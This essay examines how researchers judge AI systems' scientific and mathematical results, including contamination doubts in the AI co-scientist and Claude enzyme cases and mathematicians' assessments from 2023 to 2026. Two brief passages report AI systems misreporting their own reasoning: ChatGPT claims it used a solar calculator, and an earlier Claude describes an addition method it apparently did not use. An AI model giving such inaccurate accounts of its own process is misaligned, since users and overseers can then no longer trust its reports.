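Caplan had to write a new exam before he could believe GPT-4's A. Scientists with an unpublished discovery already have a question whose answer should not be in any model's training data. In early 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, put such a question to the AI co-scientist, a research system that Google had not yet released. Its top suggestion was his team's unpublished explanation, and he wrote to Google to ask whether the company had access to his computer.

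### How resistance genes acquire virus tails

Penadés studies how genes that help bacteria resist drugs spread from one species to another. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, carry some of these genes. A typical phage has a shell containing DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only a narrow range of bacteria, so a phage can infect only those.

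Some stretches of bacterial DNA can also move between cells by using parts that phages make. Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa worked on a type called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), which can carry genes for drug resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own capsids (virus shells) and packs its DNA into them, but it needs a tail from a phage to get that DNA into another bacterium.

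The puzzle was that cf-PICIs occur in more species than the tail of a single phage could explain. The Imperial team found that the shells can attach to the tails of different phages, including loose tails outside cells. A shell made inside *E. coli*, for example, might pick up a tail from a phage that infects *Klebsiella* and deliver its DNA to *Klebsiella*. The researchers call this "tail piracy", according to HEAL Security.

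### Penadés's test

Imperial researchers tried Google's AI co-scientist before its release through a partnership with the company, as Levey reports in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The system consists of several agents, which are copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 model with different jobs. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards an AI co-scientist* that some agents propose hypotheses while others criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rework the best. The agents can also search the web.

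Penadés describes the test in the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*. He gave the co-scientist a short prompt about the puzzle, and two days later it returned five hypotheses, the first of which involved tails from different phages. He was shopping when he found out, and asked his companion to leave him alone for an hour to digest it. His team had spent about a decade on the problem, including years of experiments to prove the explanation, which the co-scientist did not do. The researchers thought having the hypothesis at the start would still have saved them years.

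This was a clever way to test a research system. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that it can take decades to find out whether an AI system's hypothesis is right. A laboratory that already has the answer can check the system's suggestion at once. But the people who write the question also know the answer, and may give part of it away.

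### Whether the suspicion was sound

Penadés had some reason to be suspicious. The BBC reports that nobody on the team had shared the findings, and Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) adds that a pending patent had kept the results from being published. He had done what he could to rule out contamination, and the system still gave the answer. As in Caplan's case, getting an answer he had thought very unlikely made a fault in the test seem more probable.

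But secret access to his computer was one of the less likely problems with the demonstration. Google would have had to read a partner's files, pass the contents to its own system and risk the partner finding out. Google told him that it had no such access. The company had an interest in saying so, but nothing that has come out since contradicts it.

Any help more likely came from material the researchers had given the system themselves. According to Horizons, the system had Costa's research question, his introduction and his list of references. The New Scientist article *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reports that it also had a 2023 paper by the team on how this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". At that time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered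 that it could also use loose tails from outside the cell.

| Part of the explanation | Where the system could find it |
|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make their own shells | In the question, as part of their name |
| They occur in many species | In the question |
| They take tails from phages | In the team's 2023 paper |
| A phage's tail limits which bacteria it can enter | In standard microbiology |
| One shell can use the tails of phages that infect different species | Not yet published |

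The system therefore had to supply only the last part. Penadés accepts this, and told New Scientist that everything had already been published in separate pieces, which the system put together.

So there was a very large hint but not a full leak, because none of these documents is known to have stated the answer. The introduction may also have helped, even if it never mentioned different tails. People who write an introduction to their own discovery choose the facts and references that lead up to it and leave out the dead ends they spent years exploring. A reader who gets only those facts has an easier problem than the researchers had.

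### What the co-scientist added

The 2023 paper's team had the same facts and did not take the remaining step straight away, which suggests that the step was not obvious even to experts. An apparent restriction to tails from the same cell had held the researchers back, and New Scientist suggests that the system may have missed it.

If so, it matters why the system missed it. A good scientist might drop the restriction after finding the evidence for it weak, while a careless reader might never notice it. Both would reach the right hypothesis here, but the careless reader would go wrong whenever a restriction was real. One question can't show which of the two the co-scientist resembled.

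Luck is also hard to rule out. If someone who had read the 2023 paper could think of five reasonable explanations for the puzzle and ranked them at random, the right one would come first one time in five. Five is an invented number, and a specialist might give a larger or smaller one, but the paper's hint clearly made a lucky match more likely. A fairer test would have left out the 2023 paper, or had a microbiologist who didn't know the result write the background.

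The published papers' summaries of the case include little about this hint. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the system "independently proposed" the explanation while the team's findings were still unpublished, which is accurate but incomplete. The version published in Nature in May 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), describes the background given to the system as minimal. That seems to understate the help it had if the background included a paper about the same elements stealing tails. Penadés and Costa co-wrote both papers, so neither paper is an outside check on what happened.

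The Imperial team's experiments appeared in *Cell* in 2025, together with the paper by Gottweis, Penades and colleagues on the AI test. That paper concludes that AI can act as a "creative engine" for science. In Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, the researchers also present the case as a sign that AI can speed up research without replacing human insight. But Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

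Liakata and Penadés do not seem to disagree about what the system did. Much good research connects published pieces that nobody had put together, so the hint doesn't make the result worthless. Penadés already knew about his own 2023 paper, and the answer still shocked him. But the case is weaker as evidence that the system can produce ideas its sources do not already point to.

Google's other trials give some idea of how often the co-scientist's suggestions work. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues had experts choose eight of its proposed drugs for a type of leukaemia, and four clearly slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. In another trial, experts ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 open research problems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of about 2.5. On these problems, it looks like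 a useful source of ideas with a modest lead over its rivals, which is much less impressive than the headline about superbugs makes it seem.

Penadés was also enthusiastic for a reason that a leak can't explain. He thought the other four hypotheses all made sense, and his team began working on one they had never considered. If experiments confirm it, that will be stronger evidence of the system's ability than the match was. So far, though, the case for it rests on the judgment of researchers who were already impressed.

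### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

In September 2026 a scientist recognised his own unpublished work in the result of an AI project he had no part in. Anthropic had announced the result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The result concerned a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In some phages, the gene for this enzyme lies beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar row of repeats. Anthropic named the find array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

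*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new reverse transcriptase systems. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent was reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Laboratory tests later showed that phages turn the repeats into a set of short RNAs, but the scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active or found out what the system does.

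Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying these enzymes for four years. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, gives his account. Mestre found the enzymes in 2022 in very large viruses called jumbo phages, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for about three years, and Mestre had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the jumbotrons. About a year before the announcement, the team had also analysed the same viral RNA data that Anthropic's agents later retrieved, and had shared its results with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, confirmed that he and others in the field already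 knew of Mestre's work on these systems.

In an email to CNN, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his own. He wrote that he was not claiming, and could not demonstrate, that Anthropic had deliberately taken his team's work. Information about the work might somehow have reached the model through training, a concern he had already raised with The New York Times. He thought it more plausible that people had put more prior knowledge and direction into the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

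Anthropic replied in a statement on 27 September that it was not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts. It did not respond to CNN's later request for comment.

This reply contradicts Mestre's first explanation but doesn't address the second. Its remark about published work is consistent with Mestre's account, since his team had not published. Anthropic may well have found the system without knowing of his work, even though several specialists already knew about it.

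The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists guided the search by giving the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, and that they did not publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing. These experts chose a promising family of enzymes for the agents to search, which was a real help, but much less than telling them to look for repeats in jumbo phages would have been.

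Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session transcripts show Claude identifying the system by reading its DNA directly. They also found signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. If the transcripts are complete, they are good evidence that nobody pointed out the repeats during the search. They are weaker evidence that Claude had not learned about jumbotrons in training, because a model that had might also write that it had spotted a pattern. When Anthropic's researchers asked an earlier Claude model how it had added 36 and 59, it described a method it had apparently not used.

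Mestre's work could also have reached the model in a more ordinary way, through a patent application. In 2023 ReNegade Therapeutics, a company he had advised, filed an application that covered some of these enzymes and named him as a co-inventor. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so some of the enzymes may have been public before the search. The application probably did not describe the whole system, because Mestre says his team discovered the repeats more than a year before the announcement, which seems to put the discovery well after 2023.

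Penadés was in a better position than Mestre to judge his own suspicion. He had set the question, knew what the system had received, and was testing for a match. Mestre had to start from Anthropic's result and work out how it came about, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence that could settle the matter, such as the prompts and the training records. Mestre told The New York Times that coincidences happen and that nobody could be sure without looking more closely at what the agents had done. Even so, he was ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models. Finkelstein expected that many scientists might now hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools.

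### Older research on doubts of this kind

Penadés would almost certainly not have asked about his computer if the co-scientist had given a wrong answer. Scientists treat each other's studies in much the same way. Jonathan Koehler's 1993 paper *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* describes two experiments on this. In one, advanced graduate students in the sciences judged research reports whose results either agreed or disagreed with their beliefs. In the other, Koehler surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of the controversy over extrasensory perception. Both groups rated a study as better when its results fitted their beliefs, and among the students the effect was larger for those who held their beliefs strongly.

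Koehler showed that Bayesian reasoning, of the kind that fits Caplan's doubts, could justify the scientists' pattern. But he also gave reasons against judging research this way. One danger is that two camps can each mark down the other's studies and never learn from them.

The effect was smaller when Koehler's scientists judged specific features of a study, such as how well the researchers had assigned subjects to groups at random, than when they judged its overall quality. People who test AI systems may therefore rely less on their prior beliefs if they ask questions whose answers both sides can check, such as which papers the system received and who wrote the introduction, instead of asking whether they trust the result. It helps to ask these questions before seeing the result.

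In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described a deeper difficulty that he called the *experimenter's regress*. His main example was the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars had detected them. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or the other detectors did not work, perhaps. To test a detector, physicists would need to know whether there were waves as strong as Weber reported, but they needed a working detector to find that out. Each side could therefore trust the detectors that gave the result it expected.

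A sceptic who finds a new flaw in the test after every success by a language model is using the same circular reasoning, and so is an enthusiast who blames every failure on the prompt. Penadés avoided this by naming one particular fault, asking about it, and accepting the answer.

Physicists try to get out of the circle by calibrating the detector, feeding it an artificial pulse of known strength to see whether it responds. Collins objected that this assumes the pulse affects the detector as a gravitational wave would. Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the history of experiments, replied that scientists also had good independent reasons to reject Weber's result, including an error in one of his computer programs. Franklin seems right that the circle is rarely complete, because people can usually examine parts of an experiment without first agreeing on what its result should be.

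Researchers could test their suspicions of AI companies in a similar way. A laboratory could put an invented finding that nobody would guess into its private sessions with a model, then ask newer models about the subject. It would be strong evidence that the laboratory's text had reached the training data if a newer model reproduced the invention, but only weak evidence that the text had stayed private if none did.

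## Mathematicians who tested successive models, 2023 to 2026

Penadés and Caplan each judged AI systems on only a few occasions, but some mathematicians have commented on one model after another for three years or more. We can compare their opinions with each other and with what happened next. The fullest record comes from Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, and wrote an essay for Horvitz's anthology.

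### Tao's judgments up to 2024

Tao tried ChatGPT almost as soon as it came out. In an interview reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), he recalls giving it difficult problems and getting "pretty silly results". The answers were in coherent English and used the right words, but had little depth.

Terence Tao got early access to GPT-4 in spring 2023. He gave it the first few pages of a recent preprint, and it came up with half a dozen intelligent questions that an expert might ask at a talk on the paper. When GPT-4 wrote mathematics of its own, the result was often nonsense, and Tao explains in an essay that this nonsense was unusually hard to spot. He normally relies on style to "smell out" a hopeless argument. An amateur's false proof of a famous theorem, for example, may misuse standard terms. But GPT-4 wrote like an expert whether or not it was right, so Tao had to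 read line by line to check for substance. A mathematician who skimmed ten such answers could easily have overrated the model.

Tao also noticed that even the nonsense often contained relevant concepts, which an expert could sometimes turn into a correct argument. In a comment on his blog that June, Tao (2023) describes asking GPT-4 to act as a collaborator, suggesting techniques but leaving the solving to him. The results were "only mildly promising", since he already knew most of the ideas. A few times it named a concept whose relevance wasn't obvious to him, but it couldn't explain the connection. Some of these suggestions may have been luck, because a long list of plausible concepts will sometimes include a good one.

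He nevertheless predicted in his essay that "2026-level AI, when used properly" would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research, if people combined it with internet search, algebra software and programs that check proofs.

In September 2024 Terence Tao tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1, partly on questions he had already tried on earlier models. On one of them, earlier models had mentioned relevant concepts but invented the details, while o1 identified the right theorem and gave a satisfactory answer. On a harder problem in complex analysis, o1 could reach a correct solution with many hints, but it didn't produce the key ideas and made some serious mistakes. Tao compared this to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024) and said earlier models had been closer to an actually incompetent one.

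The phrase went viral, and Tao soon complained that people had misinterpreted it. He had been describing what it was like to guide o1 through a problem, not saying that it was equivalent to a graduate student in every way. In one version of the post he calls o1 a "static simulation" of a student, presumably because a real student learns from advice. He added that one or two more rounds of improvement might be enough to reach the level of a competent student.

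He was less optimistic about models working alone. In interviews with mathematicians published by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, he called it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years. He said models were bad at adjusting their strategy after a failed attempt, partly because mathematicians publish only their successes. This is consistent with his earlier forecast, since a model could be a good co-author and still need a human to work with.

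### Tao in 2026

By March 2026 Tao was routinely using AI to search the literature, write code, make plots and check whether an idea was worth pursuing. *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), an article for OpenAI about a conference that month, quotes him as calling current models "ready for primetime" because in mathematics and theoretical physics AI now "saves more time than it wastes". An earlier version of the article, OpenAI's *Terence Tao*, mentions that ChatGPT had generated images and code for a recent paper on the prime factors of consecutive integers.

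His standard had changed along with the models. In 2024 he asked whether o1 could find the key ideas in a proof. But whether a model saves time depends just as much on how long its answers take to check. Suppose a model is right half the time and a right answer saves an hour. If checking each answer takes five minutes, the user saves 25 minutes per question on average. If checking takes 40 minutes of line-by-line reading, the user loses 10. A plot or a list of references is usually much quicker to check than a proof, so models could become worth using for these tasks long before they were reliable at proofs.

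OpenAI had an interest in this verdict and chose which remarks to print, but the article also includes some unflattering ones. Tao thought models were useful assistants but not peers, and less helpful as a source of deep original ideas. He warned, as he had in 2023, that they could produce polished arguments that hid a weak step, and he recommended checking proofs with software such as Lean. His forecast of a trustworthy co-author was therefore roughly right about how useful models would be, but mathematicians still had to check the models' arguments before trusting them.

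In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a casual social media post, as described in Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The counterexample had come from work with the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, such a map sends any two different points to different places when they are close enough together. The conjecture said that this holds however far apart the points are. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle. They note that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

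The counterexample is a map of three-dimensional space with complex coordinates. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can do the algebra can check this, so it doesn't matter how persuasively the model writes.

Tao asked how such a map could exist at all. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, he calculated that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant could have been nonzero and all had to vanish. Three general polynomials of the map's degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. He thought a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

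He then rebuilt the example from the multiplication of polynomials:

1. Multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) comes from three different pairs, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. So different pairs can go to the same place.
2. Allow only pairs that have no root in common, and fix their scale. A small change to a pair can't turn one of the three splittings into another, so pairs that are close together go to different places.
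3. These pairs form a four-dimensional space of the wrong shape. But a well-chosen three-dimensional slice turns out to be ordinary space in disguise, and restricting the multiplication to this slice gives the counterexample.

Tao could verify the last step by calculation, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it and called it a "miracle". He had used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. In 2023 he had looked for anything of substance in GPT-4's mathematics, whereas this time the result was certainly correct and he still had to understand it.

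### Knuth's twenty questions and "Claude's Cycles"

Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, started with a much less mathematical trial. In April 2023 he thought of twenty questions while cycling home and had a graduate student put them to ChatGPT. Knuth (2023) wrote all the questions before seeing any answers and published the answers unedited. He didn't need the information and was interested only in the form of the answers.

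He thought the prose was better than 99% of what people write, but the facts were often wrong. ChatGPT gave Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* 51 chapters and an epilogue, when it has 77 chapters and no epilogue. It didn't mention that stock markets are closed on Saturdays. Knuth observed that its confident tone made the invented chapters almost impossible to doubt for anyone who didn't know the book. (Checkers slip too. Knuth says that the novel has four parts and then lists five.)

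Knuth's marks also depended on what he was looking for. ChatGPT said that the sun would be directly overhead in Kagoshima on 4 July, which is impossible that far north. The next question was "Why did you say that?", and it answered that it had used a solar calculator. Knuth wanted to know whether it understood the words "you" and "that", so he passed it "with flying colors". A tester interested in honesty would probably have failed it, since it almost certainly hadn't used a calculator.

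Knuth decided to leave such research to others and to work on concepts that were "authentic and trustworthy". But his student had used an older model than GPT-4. In early May the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who created the Mathematica software, gave GPT-4 a programming question Knuth had sent him. Knuth called its one-line answer "amazing". Unlike Wolfram's own reply, it used the operator Knuth had asked about.

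Almost three years later, *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) opens with "Shock! Shock!" because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem that Knuth had been working on for several weeks. The problem concerns a cube of m × m × m points, where stepping off one side brings you back on the opposite side. Three arrows leave each point, one along each axis. The task is to sort the arrows into three sets so that following the arrows of any one set takes you through every point exactly once and back to the start. Knuth wanted a method that works for every m above 2. He had solved the case m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for m from 4 to 16.

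Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's own words and told it to record its progress after every program it ran. Claude tried simple formulas, brute force and random searches. One approach came close, but Claude then showed that it could not work. On its 31st attempt, after about an hour, Claude wrote a program that worked for odd m. Stappers checked the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof. Kim Morrison soon had the proof checked in Lean.

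Claude had less success with even m. It got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own programs correctly. Within days, another friend had used GPT-5.3-Codex to find a method for even m and GPT-5.4 Pro to produce a 14-page proof, which Knuth called apparently flawless.

Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". The models had clearly improved a great deal, but his two notes can't show how much of the difference in results was due to the models. In 2023 ChatGPT got one try at each question and couldn't test its answers. In 2026 Claude could run programs and learn from thirty failures, while Stappers restarted it after errors and kept reminding it to take notes. The cycles problem also suited repeated attempts, because a program could immediately check whether a solution was right.

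### Ono and the Berkeley meeting

Ken Ono, a number theorist, has given two rather different accounts of o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* (2025), mathematicians met in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025 to finish a set of problems for the FrontierMath benchmark. They tried to write problems that they could solve but o4-mini could not.

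Ono was a judge at the meeting and a consultant for Epoch AI. In Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, he describes giving o4-mini a problem that experts "would recognize as an open question in number theory". In about ten minutes it searched the literature, practised on a simpler version and gave the right answer, with a note that no citation was necessary because it had computed the number itself. Ono called its reasoning "frightening" and said such models were already outperforming most of the best graduate students in the world.

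Ono probably knew the answer to the "open" problem, or had a way to compute it, because each problem had to have a definite answer that a computer could check. The group did eventually find ten problems that o4-mini couldn't solve.

He sounded more measured by April 2026. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he recalls arriving very sceptical because earlier versions of ChatGPT would say that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. He was impressed by o4-mini's knowledge of the literature. The model might not get a research-level problem right, but "it said the right things and it knew the right papers", which would take a new graduate student months. He was depressed for two months afterwards. He now described language models as awesome librarians that still make mistakes.

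Both accounts can be true, since a model that often fails can still astonish an expert by solving one hard problem. But by 2026 Ono worked for and held shares in Axiom Math, a startup that builds tools for checking proofs. His later view, that models know a great deal but need checking, suits that business.

Other mathematicians objected to the press coverage. In *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, written with help from five colleagues, Asok (2025) said that the meeting was not secret in any dramatic sense, because Epoch AI had advertised it on social media and the confidentiality agreement covered only the problems. Asok agreed that mathematicians were impressed, but thought that reports of models being "faster" or "better" than professionals were exaggerated, since a calculator is also faster than a mathematician at adding.

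Asok also describes weaknesses that the Scientific American article leaves out. The models showed no aptitude for geometry and couldn't draw and manipulate simple diagrams of knots. In combinatorics they applied standard methods well, but they failed when a problem needed several steps and some ingenuity, even when given the correct first steps. Stories about solved problems spread from group to group and created "a kind of echo effect", which may have made the successes seem more numerous than they were.

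### Calling a problem easy after a model has solved it

Asok reports that when o4-mini or another model got an answer right, its written working sometimes showed that it had solved a much simpler, related problem. The question's writer had unintentionally set a problem with the same answer as the simpler one.

People often assume that any problem a model has solved must have been easier than its author thought. There is a reasonable argument for this. Suppose mathematicians have barely tried 200 of 1,000 open problems and have worked hard on the other 800. If a model solves 10% of the neglected problems and 0.5% of the others, it will solve 20 neglected problems and 4 of the others. Neglected problems will then make up 83% of its successes, although they are only a fifth of the list.

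Tao warned that the many problems Paul Erdős left behind vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. A problem may have been open for fifty years without anyone seriously trying it, and several "solved" problems turned out to have published solutions already.

This argument is about the average problem, though, and we need other evidence to say that a particular one was easy. Sometimes that evidence is a demonstrated shortcut. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote two of FrontierMath's hardest problems, found that the models' solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes another case, in which GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of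 the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The success is therefore weaker evidence of original reasoning, but the problem was not easy for anyone without the preprint, and finding it was useful research in itself.

None of the authors whose reactions appear in the report on the earlier record said outright that their problem was easier than they had thought. Dan Romik was impressed. Ono was generally favourable but wanted a more rigorous explanation. Joel Hass suggested a harder version of his problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too. Asking for a harder version is much better than declaring the first one easy, even if it can look like raising the standard after the fact, because the model can fail the new test.

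Authors can also make a problem look harder than it is. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two problems that the model should have been credited with solving. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

Difficulty is harder to judge when nobody can point to a shortcut and the solution only looks simple afterwards. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, gives an example in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026). He gave the model questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson about adding the members of a set to each other. The set {0, 1, 2} gives five different sums, from 0 to 4, while {0, 1, 3} gives six, the most possible for three numbers. Nathanson had shown that sets of k whole numbers between 0 and 2^k − 1 can produce every possible number of sums, and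 asked whether a smaller range would do.

After 17 minutes, ChatGPT had reduced the range to roughly k², which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. For 20 numbers, 2^k − 1 is more than a million, while k² is 400. Gowers thinks Nathanson's argument in effect used powers of 2 as a building block, because all their sums are different. ChatGPT used a well-known kind of set with the same property but much smaller numbers. Gowers suggests Nathanson didn't do this because his proof was written in another way, and the idea becomes obvious only after someone has redescribed the proof. That redescription may have been the hard part, and a reader who sees only the finished solution will miss it.

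ChatGPT then improved a more general result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, with no mathematical input from Gowers. Rajagopal wrote that he had good intuition for ChatGPT's construction "in hindsight", but he called the main idea original and clever, and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. Gowers thought the result would make a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis, although it relied heavily on Rajagopal's work. Tao's doubt that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years now looked too pessimistic, at least for modest results like this one.

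Hindsight briefly influenced Knuth too. After a reader found an especially simple solution to the cycles problem, Knuth remarked that he would have found it himself if he had looked carefully through his list of 760 solutions, where it was number 369. But he had made that list only because of Claude's solution.

The best protection is to record how hard a problem seems before anyone solves it. Will Brian did this for a problem about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that he and Paul Larson had posed the problem in 2019 and tried several times to solve it without success. Brian estimated that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried it, and that an expert would need one to three months. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price then got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro.

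After the model solved the problem, Brian said in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* that he had wondered whether its approach might be possible, but that "it seemed hard to work out". One reader of the announcement suggested that Barreto and Price had steered the model to the answer, and compared the result to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Steering can't explain the solutions Epoch AI also got in a standard set-up without Barreto and Price. In that set-up, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the problem in two of four attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 in one.

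Three older or weaker models each failed all four of their attempts. This is weak evidence about any one model, since a model with a 53% success rate would still fail four times in a row about one time in twenty. But together the results suggest that the problem became solvable because models improved, rather than because someone finally asked a model to solve it.

Epoch AI also rates the importance of its open problems before they are solved. *About FrontierMath* explains that the editors choose the lower rating when they are unsure, because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after its solution. This makes it less tempting to downgrade solved problems, but it also means that some ratings are probably too low. A problem rated as only modestly important may still be very hard.

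### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

No one is likely to say that P versus NP was neglected. It is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A completed sudoku grid is quick to check, for example, but no known method fills in very large grids quickly in every case. Most experts believe the answer is no, written P ≠ NP, but in early December 2026 Quanta Magazine reported that the question was still open.

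By then AI had produced a series of results in complexity theory, the field that P versus NP belongs to. Scott Aaronson, who had given GPT-4 a B on his quantum computing final, wrote on his blog on 25 November that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. This went much further than his measured praise for GPT-5 in September 2025.

Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that P ≠ NP. But in his December post "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown" he saw no good approach to a proof, and he stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

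Fortnow and Aaronson seem to disagree mainly about whether recent progress will carry over to P versus NP. If models mostly succeed by combining known methods, Fortnow has a strong case, because complexity theorists have proved that several broad families of methods can't settle the problem. Aaronson helped to prove one of these results, so his optimism makes most sense if he expects models to find a new kind of argument, or to help people find one. The Jacobian counterexample shows that AI can help settle a famous question, but a counterexample is a single object that anyone can check, while a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm.

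Unlike Caplan's bet, the disagreement between Aaronson and Fortnow has no deadline, because Aaronson didn't say how soon "not far" was and only a proof could show that Fortnow is wrong.

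## Experiments on what people infer from a few answers

Aaronson and Fortnow drew different conclusions from the same run of AI results, and nobody can yet say which of them is right. An experiment can test people's predictions sooner. Researchers can show people one or more of a model's answers, ask how it will do on other questions, and compare these predictions with its actual results.

### How one answer changes what people expect

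*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 judgements about what one answer from a language model implies about another. Participants recruited online first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and covered subjects such as law, literature and mathematics.

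In a pilot that paired questions at random, most pairs didn't change the estimate. Vafa and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in later stages. The full collection therefore contains many more changed estimates than random pairs would have produced.

After training, BERT was given one pair that had changed most people's minds and one that hadn't, and it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. A simpler program that used only whether the first answer was right scored 60%, so people must generalise in fairly consistent ways. GPT-4, given ten examples, scored only 64%.

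Vafa and colleagues then had BERT predict people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs of questions. The average predicted chance that people would change their view of a model was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. For example, BERT predicted that people would probably not change their view of a model's chemistry after it got a basic question about colour right, but would be more likely to if it got that question wrong. BERT's training data contained unusually many changes of mind, so both figures may be too high, but the gap between them is more trustworthy.

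These habits can lead people to get more wrong answers from a better model. Suppose one model answers every arithmetic question correctly but can't do any other mathematics. A second model is just as good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who has noticed the first model's limits asks it ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. A user who has seen the second model do multivariable calculus assumes it can do any mathematics, asks it ten questions of each of the three kinds, and gets 20 right answers out of 30.

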